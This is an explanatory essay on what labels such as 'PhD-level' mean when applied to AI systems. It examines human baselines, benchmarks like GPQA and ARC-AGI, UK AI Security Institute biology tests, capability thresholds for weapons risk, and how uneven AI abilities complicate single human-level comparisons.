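# Human credential levels such as "PhD-level" as yardsticks for AI risk

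## What is being compared when an AI system is called "PhD-level"

People often describe an AI system by comparing it to a kind of person. A company advertises a chatbot that answers like someone with a doctorate, a government tester reports that a model can do the work of an apprentice hacker, and a safety policy warns of software that could help a novice build a weapon. Each description uses a credential yardstick, which measures a system, a task or a danger by a person's training or experience. The systems are mostly general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT, which write code, answer exam questions and operate other software, so people compare them with a person because they can't be rated on a single job. AI developers also use credential yardsticks to decide when a new model needs extra safeguards, and lawmakers have adopted similar wording.

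### Some terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 279 questions on laboratory methods and how to fix virus experiments that go wrong.

A benchmark score means little by itself, since 60% could be excellent or poor. Researchers therefore recruit people to attempt the same tasks, and their score is the human baseline. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, the human baseline for a set of more than 280 biology questions is 38%. Baselines vary considerably in quality. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that they need more rigour and openness before they can support meaningful comparisons between people and machines.

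Uplift is how much better a person does with an AI system than with the other tools available. When the UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable set compared with those who had only the internet.

CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, such as nerve gas or a deliberately released virus. A capability threshold is a stated ability that obliges a developer to add safeguards once its AI system has it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) collects thresholds from the Forum's members, which are large AI companies. Amazon's threshold is typical and, as of May 2025, covered any model whose interactive, expert-level instruction would let a non-specialist reliably make and use a CBRN weapon.

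### The three parts of a credential yardstick

To check the claim "this model is at PhD level in biology", someone has to specify who the model is compared with (the reference person), what both must do (the set of tasks), and how their results must compare for the claim to be true (the rule of comparison). Speakers usually specify only the reference person.

The term "PhD-level" doesn't specify which PhD holders an AI system is being compared with. Someone with a doctorate in biology may have studied fruit fly genetics or modelled fish stocks, and either might do badly on questions about growing viruses. For its baselines, the UK AI Security Institute recruited people with doctorates in relevant topics or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. A model might beat that group and still do worse than the few specialists who work on the exact topic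 of the questions.

The comparison also depends on the conditions under which the human participants worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires developers who use a human baseline to state how long the participants had and what resources they could consult. It gives full credit only to developers who also explain how they motivated the participants. The reasoning is that a tired volunteer with no books underperforms, just as a badly prompted model does. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the problems, paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Outperforming these researchers is a stronger result than outperforming the same people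 without that preparation.

Whether a model counts as "PhD-level" also depends on the tasks chosen. On the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions, the best models released by October 2025 scored up to 60% above the human baseline (about 61% against 38%). The same models struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. They could find the right DNA sequences in online databases and then fail to join them in the right order. The institute gives no human score for the plasmid task, so the models can only be compared with what trained specialists ordinarily manage. Even so, "PhD-level in biology" looks true if biology means answering questions, but doubtful if it includes this fairly routine design work. Newer models may well have closed that gap, but the label would still depend on the choice of tasks.

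The rule of comparison gets the least attention, but an example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on it. Suppose three biologists with doctorates and one AI model attempt four tasks, each scored out of 100.

| | Literature questions | Protocol writing | Troubleshooting | Plasmid design | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist A | 40 | 70 | 40 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Biologist B | 80 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 55 |
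| Biologist C | 45 | 45 | 75 | 80 | 61.25 |
| Average of the three | 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 | 56.25 |
| Best human score on each task | 80 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 76.25 |
| AI model | 90 | 80 | 85 | 5 | 65 |

If "PhD level" means beating the average biologist's mean score across tasks, the model qualifies, and it also beats each of the three biologists individually. If it means matching the average of the best human scores on each task, the model falls short, with 65 against 76.25. Every biologist in the table also falls short, because none of them had the best score on every task. If it means matching the average biologist on every task, the model fails badly because it scored 5 on plasmid design.

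The same model's result depends on the choice of tasks as well as the rule. Without the plasmid column, the model passes under every rule, averaging 85 against 75 for the best human scores. If the column counts twice because the laboratory in question mostly designs plasmids, the model's average drops to 53, below the average biologist's 57.

Researchers use different rules to set the human baseline. *TasteVal* had at least two experts attempt each task and took the best attempt as the expert baseline. This rule is demanding, and more so when more experts take part, since the best of twenty attempts will usually beat the best of two. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing an AI system and a large sample of people on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and attention. It describes a system that scores above the median person on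 all ten, and a stronger one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. It notes that matching the top scorer in the sample would be stronger still, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Its reference person is also a long way from a PhD, since the sample is meant to represent adults who have at least finished secondary school.

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ enormously and nobody has agreed on the tasks, on how to combine abilities into one result, or on how much time and equipment each side gets. He calls it a sociological comparison that cannot define anything. This seems right about the phrase on its own, and it applies equally to "PhD-level" when the people, tasks and conditions are left unspecified. The objection is much weaker against a claim that specifies them, such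 as "The model outscored the average of these biologists on these questions, with the same time and tools", which can be tested. That claim covers far less than "PhD level in biology", however, and most of the trouble comes from people who test the narrow claim and then announce the broad one.

### The system, the task and the user

Credential yardsticks cause a further confusion, because the same words serve for three different claims.

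Calling an AI system "PhD-level" can mean that it performs as well as a person with a PhD. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that using it felt "like talking to an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert". He did not specify the tasks on which he was comparing GPT-5 with such an expert, or a rule for judging whether it matched one. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes the remark in his blog post *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025). To ask whether GPT-5 was PhD-level, he had to supply his own test, the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk.

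A task's level describes the training a person would normally need to do it. The UK AI Security Institute sorts its computer-security tasks by the skill and experience a human would need. In 2025 it tested the first model to complete any "expert-level tasks typically requiring over 10 years of experience for a human practitioner". The ten-year figure describes the tasks, and the institute did not claim that the model had the all-round ability of someone with that much experience.

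The user's level is the training of the person the AI helps. As worded in May 2025, OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical risk covers a model that meaningfully helps "novice" actors create known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The threshold does not rate the model itself against a novice or an expert.

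Two of these claims can appear in the same sentence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, opens with the observation that leading systems "answer PhD-level science questions as well as subject-matter experts". Here "PhD-level" describes the difficulty of the questions, while "as well as subject-matter experts" describes how well the systems answer them.

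Each step from one kind of comparison to another needs its own argument, including the step from rating a task as expert-level to calling the system an expert. In the same period in which a model first completed an expert-rated security task, the best models completed apprentice-rated tasks, which need less than a year's experience, only about half the time. A human with ten years' experience would not fail half of the trainee exercises. Success on an expert-rated task is therefore weak evidence that the system is an expert, unless someone also shows that it succeeds reliably across a fair range of such tasks.

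The step from what a system can do to what its user can do with it matters most for danger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the AI model Beam among the highest performers on the Virology Capabilities Test, but cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. The evaluation also used only the 107 questions that work without images, so the score covers only part of the test. A claim about novices based on Beam's score assumes that a novice would know what to ask, could tell a good answer from a bad one, and could then carry it out in the laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about its members' thresholds, noting that information may not be enough for someone who lacks a laboratory and cannot obtain dangerous materials.

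A model that knows much less than any specialist might still help beginners a great deal by explaining textbook material patiently and clearly. Anyone who wants to know whether a model helps novices therefore has to test novices instead of relying on an expert baseline.

### Why people measure danger this way

Credential labels appeal partly because they are familiar. Most readers know roughly what a graduate can do that a school-leaver can't, and when they would call in a specialist. A score of 61% on a private set of biology questions means little to a minister or a journalist. "Better than people with doctorates" is easier to grasp, though it often implies more than the score supports.

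The more substantial reason is that the need for expertise has long been a barrier to causing mass harm. Few people have the training to do it with a pathogen, and most of those who do don't want to, so very few people have been both able and willing. An AI system that supplies the missing training increases the number of people who are able, without anyone becoming more malicious. Current thresholds are based on this idea. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they all focus on help that bridges the gap between people with little scientific training and people with the specialised knowledge to create biological threats. If the barrier consists of training, it is natural to describe its erosion in terms of levels of training.

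There is evidence that AI systems now supply some expertise that used to be scarce. The UK AI Security Institute found that models write detailed laboratory protocols in seconds, a task that takes a human expert several hours, and concluded that some barriers that confined risky research to trained specialists are eroding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends this to some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. It cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at finding faults in virology procedures.

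How much this adds to the danger depends on how much of the barrier was lack of knowledge. Some of the experts cited there hold that the difficulty of obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures would still stop most novices. Others disagree about whether AI mainly speeds up existing experts or brings in people with no expertise. If the first group is right, a yardstick that measures only knowledge will overstate the danger from novices, and if AI mostly speeds up trained people, a threshold about novices applies to the wrong users.

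The main doubt about credential yardsticks is that human abilities come in bundles. A doctorate in virology is good evidence that a person has many more basic skills that nobody examined, but an AI system can have the rare skill and lack a basic one. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on the abilities that AI still lacks, attributes this to missing mental processes that underlie human performance. It concludes that people's intuitions about how an AI system's behaviour will carry over between tasks are badly wrong.

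## What a doctorate certifies and what the tests behind "PhD-level" measure

A doctorate certifies a set of abilities, the most distinctive of which is doing original research. The tests behind most "PhD-level" claims measure an overlapping set that does not include original research.

### What the degree certifies

A doctoral candidate spends several years on one narrow problem, discovers something new about it, and defends the work before specialists who would probably notice if it were wrong. The research requirement is newer than the degree. According to *What is a PhD*, European universities conceived the doctorate in the late Middle Ages to distinguish people who had studied carefully for many years and passed rigorous examinations. Many programmes still have examinations, but candidates must now produce significant original research.

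A doctorate certifies little about knowledge outside the dissertation topic, and fields have narrowed as knowledge has become more specialised. It also doesn't certify unusual intelligence, according to the biologist Claus Wilke, quoted on the data blog FlowingData. He argues that a candidate needs tenacity more than brilliance, and grants that AI models presumably have the tenacity, as long as somebody pays for the computing.

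### Proposed meanings for a machine

Lance Fortnow's test of understanding a paper or talk leaves out factual knowledge because anyone can look facts up. He modelled it on the oral exam in many doctoral programmes, where examiners question a candidate about a list of papers. In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* he tried a version of it on GPT-5 with two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper showed that the method is optimal and the other that it is not. He found the answers a little more technical than he would have liked, but thought GPT-5 would probably have passed.

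One reader replied that oral exams work well on people because people can't remember much that they don't understand. A pass is much weaker evidence of understanding in a model, which has trained on far more text than any student could read. Another reader proposed a stricter meaning, under which a system is PhD-level if someone can direct it to write a thesis. The supervisor gives the system a research paper and asks it to extend the theorem to a new case. The system asks the clarifying questions a bright student might ask and then writes a new paper. This reader would accept a minimum-effort thesis if respectable mathematics journals would publish the results.

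Wilke's standard is higher still. Doctoral research happens at the edge of human knowledge, so he requires a system to handle situations that few people have encountered or written about. It must also reason, reflect on its own thinking, and build and keep updating an accurate mental model of its topic. He thinks current AI models lack these abilities.

By 2026, AI systems very likely meet Fortnow's definition. His own trial had only one examiner and two papers, but it used a model from August 2025, and later models are considerably stronger.

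The thesis standard now looks attainable for AI in mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, includes two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians have long tried to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie close together, and for more than a decade the best proven limit on the gap was 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240, and Astra helped to lower it to 186. The other result improves a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps. A student who did either under supervision would have the core of a thesis. However, OpenAI's phrase "helped establish" doesn't specify how much the mathematicians contributed, and a product announcement presents successes without the failed attempts. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a proof can be checked without a laboratory.

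These results count against Wilke's claim that models cannot work at the edge of knowledge, at least in mathematics. His requirement of an accurate mental model is harder to assess. In The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia*, a researcher reports that in two of 18 cases, models chose an existing method that he had not thought of and that worked very well. He compares these choices to suggestions from a competent collaborator. He also saw many mistakes that he considers "severely not" PhD level, including repeated use of the same invented command option. A student with a sound grasp of the tool would probably stop after the first error message. No short trial can show whether a system maintains an accurate understanding of a topic over years, which is the part of Wilke's definition closest to what a doctorate involves.

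### GPQA

Developers usually support the "PhD-level" label with a set of hard questions that both the model and some degree holders have answered, and seldom with an oral exam or a thesis. The best known set is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), where "Google-proof" means that searching the web shouldn't be enough to find the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how Rein and colleagues built it. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions, each with four possible answers. Other specialists, who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field, then answered them. So did highly skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average.

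The specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect, and the outsiders got 34%. Blind guessing yields 25%, so the outsiders did only a little better than chance. If people either know an answer or guess at random, a score *p* implies that they know a share (*p* − 0.25) / 0.75 of the answers, which is about 53% for the specialists and 12% for the outsiders. These figures are rough because real test-takers can often rule out one or two options, but they show that half an hour of searching helped the outsiders little.

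Most published model scores use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if the specialists who checked it answered correctly and no more than one of three outsiders did. Vals AI, an independent testing company, has a *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, with scores for models going back several years. The table combines some of those scores with GPT-4's score from when GPQA came out and OpenAI's own figure for Astra.

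| Model | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, at GPQA's release | 39% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 50% |
| o1 | 73% |
| o3 | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% |

A score of 96% means about eight wrong answers out of 198, and a single answer can change the order of the leading models. Vals AI has therefore stopped running the test on new models.

The specialists' 65% comes from the full set, though people often compare it with models' scores on Diamond. Scores on Diamond from the specialists who checked the questions would be misleading, because their correct answers helped decide which questions went into it. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, put the specialists' average on Diamond at about 70%. The best models now score well above all of these figures, including the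 corrected 74%. GPQA's questions are public, so some models may have been trained on them, though this is unlikely to explain the whole margin.

GPQA therefore supports the claim that models answer hard science questions with known answers better than people with doctorates in the field. None of its questions requires discovering something new, choosing a problem worth studying or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. GPQA follows a design that Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes as text only, easy to grade, and short enough for experts to finish in several hours. Doctoral work takes years, and examiners have to use judgement to assess it.

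Harder questions don't remove this limit. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Astra scores 57.2% on it with tools, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. The exam's makers, quoted by the University of Sydney (2026), caution that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions" and cutting-edge scientific knowledge.

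Epoch AI suggests having the people who already judge human work judge AI work too, which is much closer to a doctoral examination. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for the contestants. Epoch AI would extend this to conference prizes and law reviews. Such tests are slower and messier than multiple choice, but they measure something closer to what a doctorate certifies.

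### The UK institute's baselines in biology and chemistry

The UK AI Security Institute's tests avoid some of GPQA's weaknesses. The questions are private, so models are less likely to have seen them in training, and open-ended, so nobody can score 25% by guessing. The biology set and a matching chemistry set cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge.

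The recruited experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, according to the caption of the institute's chart. The accompanying text gives a range of approximately 40–50% for doctorate holders, which loosely fits both scores. But the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives 40–50% as the average score of biology doctorates on the biology questions, directly above a chart that still shows 38%. The institute seems to have applied the range for both subjects to biology alone. The 38% is the better number to use for biology, since the institute plots its model scores against it.

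The headline comparison depends on the baseline. The best models' score of 61% is 60% higher than a baseline of 38%, but only 36% higher than one of 45% and 22% higher than one of 50%.

Models scored about 40% below the biology baseline in 2022 and first beat it at the beginning of 2024. The institute gives no date for chemistry, where it described performance in 2025 as "quickly catching up".

The institute says knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give, so it also tests more practical work. In one group of tasks, models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI judges mark each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would fail. The institute then had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory to check the marks. Models began to produce feasible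 protocols in late 2024.

Another group of questions covers troubleshooting common problems in experiments. Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested did so. The best model scored a little over 80%, which is almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms. AI models also mark these answers, and the institute still regards checking the reliability of their marking as an important unsolved part of its method.

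For the third group, the institute added photographs of the kind a beginner might send when asking for help, such as colonies in a petri dish. Until mid-2025, models gave far worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would. They then overtook the expert baselines, which were 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks.

These tests come closer to a researcher's daily work than GPQA does, and the protocols that people tried in a laboratory are the best evidence among them. But the tests cover only parts of that work, each with a marking scheme written in advance. They support the claim that a model is better than these experts at advising on known procedures, which matters for safety but falls short of what a doctorate certifies.

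### How the recruited group changes the result

People with doctorates got most of the institute's biology questions wrong. The questions may be hard, but who is tested and under what conditions can change a human baseline just as much. Wei and colleagues reviewed how researchers set these baselines. According to Romero and colleagues, who include one of the review's authors, the faults it documented were small or convenience samples, different tests for people and models, and results reported without their uncertainty.

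The average score of a small group of specialists is an imprecise estimate of how specialists in general would score. Suppose that specialists' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of *n* specialists then has a standard error of 15/√*n*, which is 6.7 points for five people and 2.1 points for fifty. The 95% confidence interval extends about 19 points either side of the average for five people, and about 4 points for fifty. A model that scores ten points above the average of fifty specialists is therefore almost certainly better than specialists in general, but one that does so against only five may not be.

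*STREAM (ChemBio)*, drawing on Wei and colleagues, warns that weak incentives lower the human baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A larger sample does not correct this, because the added experts would be just as poorly motivated.

Time limits can reverse a result. *K-Bench* (2026) cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024. AI agents outscored human experts on these tasks when both had two hours, but the experts outscored the agents when both had eight. Agents have improved greatly since, so the time limit at which experts overtake them has probably changed.

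People and models often take different versions of a test. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, researchers sometimes shorten the test for people to save money, or mark people only on questions that match their expertise. The comparison is even harder when people can use AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an AI agent builds other AI agents, and two people who had not written the task attempted each one under similar conditions, with access to the programming assistant Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent trailed the better of the two attempts on most tasks, but people without AI might well have done worse. *TasteVal* handled this better by having its human experts and the AI systems use the same AI model to write code, so the comparison mainly reflects who chose the better experiments.

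### One score, above and below "PhD level"

Whether a GPQA score looks strong or weak depends heavily on the people it is compared with. A model that scored 50% on the full set would beat the skilled outsiders by 16 points and trail the specialists by 15.

For example, suppose that a test consists entirely of virology questions and that everyone in the baseline group has a doctorate in biology. In this invented case, virologists score 72% on average, the other biologists score 32%, and an AI model scores 56%. If a share *s* of the group are virologists, the baseline is (32 + 40*s*)%.

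| Who sits the test | Share of virologists | Baseline | The model's 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists only | 100% | 72% | 16 points below |
| Half virologists, half other biologists | 50% | 52% | 4 points above |
| Biology doctorates at random, one in ten a virologist | 10% | 36% | 20 points above |

The model is "above PhD level" whenever fewer than 60% of the comparison group are virologists. Every row is a legitimate baseline of people with biology doctorates, and a press release could use any of them.

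The same thing can happen when everyone is a specialist. Suppose instead that the test covers ten branches of biology equally, and the researchers recruit an expert in each. If each expert answers only the questions in their own branch, the baseline is 72%. If the same experts each answer every question, they are specialists on a tenth of the test and outsiders on the rest, and the baseline drops to 36%. This may partly explain why doctorate holders score as low as 38% on a test that ranges across biology, although difficult questions would also produce low scores.

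The right baseline depends on the risk being assessed. If the concern is that a model could replace a virologist whom a malicious group failed to recruit, the model should be compared with virologists. If the group already has a biologist from another field, the model should be compared with that biologist, and a model that scores 56% would do considerably better on the test.

### Whether a rough baseline is good enough

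Even an imperfect human baseline is usually better than none. *K-Bench* tests models on 178 requests that scientists sent to an AI service, but no human expert attempted any of them, so *K-Bench* acknowledges that the models' distance from human performance is unknown. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that when new models are compared only with older ones, each can look like a small step up while the absolute level becomes alarming. Romero and colleagues criticize most human baselines, but they still want to keep people as the reference and propose scales based on the whole world's population.

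The reply is weaker when the error has a known direction and someone benefits from it. A human baseline that is too low makes a model look more capable, which leads a safety team to add safeguards early and lets a marketing department claim wrongly that the model outperforms people. Early safeguards cost money and make the model somewhat less useful, but a false marketing claim misleads the public, so a baseline that is good enough for an internal warning may not be good enough for an advertisement.

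How precise a baseline needs to be also depends on how far the model's score is from it. On GPQA, plausible specialist baselines run from 65% to 74%, so recruiting better specialists would not change the conclusion for a model that scores 96%. The UK institute's biology result is less secure because its best model scored about 61%, and specialists answering only questions on their exact topics might have scored higher. A stricter baseline could therefore have reversed the conclusion for models released by October 2025, though later models may score too high for that.

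## Whether a system with uneven abilities can have one human level

Even a sound human baseline covers only the abilities that its test measures, while "PhD-level in biology" covers many abilities at once. An AI system might be far better than biologists at some of them and far worse at others. There is a short argument that such a system has no single human level:

1. A system's abilities form a list of scores, one for each ability.
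2. One list outranks another beyond dispute only if it is at least as high on every ability.
3. AI systems are above the reference person on some abilities and below that person on others.
4. Neither therefore outranks the other, and the system has no single level until someone chooses a rule for combining the scores. Different rules give different levels.

Ranking models on several abilities at once gives what mathematicians call a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others can't. A model that scores 90 in virology and 80 in chemistry outranks one that scores 70 and 60. But the first model can't be ranked against one that scores 95 and 40 unless someone decides how much chemistry matters relative to virology.

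### Rules for combining scores

Two hypothetical AI systems attempt a three-step task. System A succeeds 95% of the time at each of the first two steps and 20% of the time at the third, while system B succeeds 70% of the time at each step. We assume that a novice succeeds at any given step 30% of the time, a graduate 50%, someone with a doctorate 70% and a top specialist 90%.

| Rule | System A | A's level | System B | B's level |
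|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | 0.70 | Doctorate | 0.70 | Doctorate |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | Below novice | 0.70 | Doctorate |
| Highest score | 0.95 | Above top specialist | 0.70 | Doctorate |

System B gets the same level under every scoring rule because its abilities are even. System A's level ranges from worse than a novice to better than a top specialist, depending on the rule. The lowest-score rule is close to the standard of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wants a system to perform well across the board.

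*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) treats these rules as settings of a single parameter, *p*. For scores *x*₁, *x*₂, … and weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … that add up to 1, the combined score is (*w*₁*x*₁^*p* + *w*₂*x*₂^*p* + …)^(1/*p*). Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average. The result approaches the lowest score as *p* falls towards minus infinity, and the highest as *p* rises towards infinity. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, A and B tie at *p* = 1, and B is ahead at every lower value and A at every higher one.

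Prunty and colleagues treat the choice of *p* as a decision about the work in question. In some work a strength makes up for a weakness, as when someone with a poor memory for appointments plans carefully. Other work has bottlenecks. For example, someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without having learned to handle a car. The task can therefore determine how to combine the scores. If a job requires several independent steps to all succeed, its chance of success is the product of their chances, and the geometric mean ranks systems correctly. If any one of several routes would do, the highest score matters much more.

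People can also disagree somewhat about the rule and still reach the same conclusion. Suppose they accept a weighted average but disagree about how much the third step should count. If its weight is *w* and the other two steps share the rest, A's average is 0.95 − 0.75*w*. Everyone who gives the third step less than 60% of the weight can agree that A's average is above the graduate's 0.5. The argument that a level needs a rule doesn't imply that all rules are equally good.

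Some evidence suggests that the choice of rule often makes little difference. Prunty and colleagues estimated the abilities of six AI systems from Google and OpenAI, scored their suitability for 18 kinds of work, and then varied *p* over a wide range. On average, nearly 12 of the 15 pairs of systems kept the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first in 17 kinds of work and lost first place in the other, administration, only at the most extreme setting, *p* = 2.

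But all six systems were strong and weak in similar places. They did best on factual memory, language and social understanding, and worst on planning actions and reasoning about objects. When two systems' scores follow the same pattern and one system is higher overall, it is higher on almost every ability, so nearly every rule for combining the scores ranks it first. A person's scores probably follow a different pattern. The study did not profile any people, so its reassuring result about choosing between AI models can't be carried over to comparing a model with a biologist.

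### Which abilities go on the list

The argument assumes a list of abilities to compare, and researchers disagree about what should be on it. Burnell and colleagues use ten faculties. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities and asked two AI models to rate how much of each ability every test question demanded. They dropped two abilities because the models' ratings hardly agreed, then merged the remaining 16 into eight because questions that demand one ability tend to demand several others. Their final list partly reflects which test questions were available.

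Statistical methods don't settle how many abilities language models have, either. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites one study that found three underlying abilities in 29 language models and another that found eight in 60 models, and attributes much of the difference to the rule for deciding when to stop counting. Zhu's own analysis used a stricter rule and found one ability.

The longer the list of abilities, the rarer undisputed rankings become. If abilities were unrelated, so that who was ahead on each one was a separate coin toss, the chance that one of two people would be ahead on all *n* abilities would be 2^(1−*n*), which is one in two for two abilities and one in 512 for ten. Someone who divides ability finely enough can make almost any two people impossible to rank.

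The argument that a system with uneven abilities has no single human level is weak if it relies on irrelevant abilities. A model's weakness at driving does not affect how well it advises on virus experiments, just as a virologist's inability to sing does not make her level in virology uncertain. The comparison should include only the abilities that the task uses. A narrow task may use only a few, and a system that is ahead of the reference person on all of them can be ranked above that person without a rule for combining abilities.

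### Why the same argument does not ruin levels for people

People's abilities are uneven too. The people who did badly on GPQA science questions outside their own field were highly skilled. If unevenness alone ruled out a single level, no person would have one either, and employers would be wrong to ask for a doctorate.

Employers can use a credential to judge a person's overall ability because human abilities tend to go together. Zhu traces this observation to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities someone has.

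When two abilities are correlated, a test of one helps predict the other. Suppose the correlation across the population is 0.5, and a person is two standard deviations above average on one ability, which puts her in roughly the top 2%. The best guess is that she is one standard deviation above average on the other, and the probability that she is below average on it is only about 12%. If the correlation were zero, that probability would be 50%. Selection and training strengthen the prediction for people with degrees, since a student who could not read carefully or keep records would probably not have finished.

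A person's level is a way to predict their other abilities from a limited sample, and it works fairly well for basic abilities. Prunty and colleagues note that hiring depends on this. Employers test the specialist skills that distinguish candidates and assume that all of them can perceive, reason and communicate like other adults.

A PhD helps predict a person's other abilities because abilities correlate among people. Those correlations reflect shared biology, schooling and everyday life, so the prediction fails for AI. A language model learned from text and didn't have to master ordinary tasks before it attempted chemistry. Correlations among AI models might also support predictions, but only about how a model compares with other models.

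### Evidence that AI systems are uneven

Puzzles from the ARC-AGI series give the clearest contrast with science exams. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. It also reports that leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out, although the best of them already outscored specialists on GPQA.

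Margondai and colleagues describe handling unfamiliar problems as one of the more durable human advantages, though they add that such advantages have been shrinking. Results from 2026 suggest that this one may be short-lived. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve in full. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the best AI score at release as 0.5%. The foundation measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at about 30% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September.

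Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with different supporting software, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory. The foundation therefore tested that software as well as the model. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating a system together with its built-in tools, but acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. An uneven profile therefore describes a model with particular tools, and better tools can remove a weakness without changing the model.

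The ARC-AGI results still support the claim that AI systems have been uneven, since a model that beat specialists on science questions failed at puzzles that ordinary people solved in minutes. They are weaker evidence of how uneven AI systems are in general, because the designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also suggests that tests on which the top models do badly may attract more attention. The results also go out of date quickly. Each new version has shown a large gap at first, but a system that passed the reference person on every relevant ability would clearly outrank that person, and the argument against giving it a level would no longer apply.

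Scientific reviewing provides less artificial evidence. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI reviews of 72 student projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. In each project, a small group chose a scientific question, such as how a disease spreads, and fitted a model to data that changed over time. About five students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked their reviews, added comments and combined them into one list of weaknesses. Four AI reviewers, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the same reports and code. Each could make at most 15 points, so that none could match the human list just by writing a very long one.

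On average, the AI reviewers independently found 32% to 36% of the weaknesses on the human list. One had no special instructions, and the others had checklists, course material or a procedure for challenging their own findings. These additions changed which technical faults the reviewers found, but the differences in overlap with the human list were too small to distinguish from chance.

A low overlap doesn't by itself show that AI and people have different abilities, because human reviewers also disagree with one another. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI feedback on papers from major journals overlapped with human reviews about as much as human reviews overlapped with each other. The kinds of fault each side found are more informative. The AI reviewers caught code that ran without error but calculated the wrong thing, such as a program that counted recoveries from a disease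 when the analysis needed new infections. They also caught data loaded in reverse order, and share prices treated as though markets opened 365 days a year.

People raised 271 weaknesses that all four AI reviewers missed, or nearly four per project:

| Kind of weakness that only people found | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 | 29% |
| Interpretation of results | 77 | 28% |
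| Presentation and charts | 60 | 22% |
| How to improve the model | 40 | 15% |
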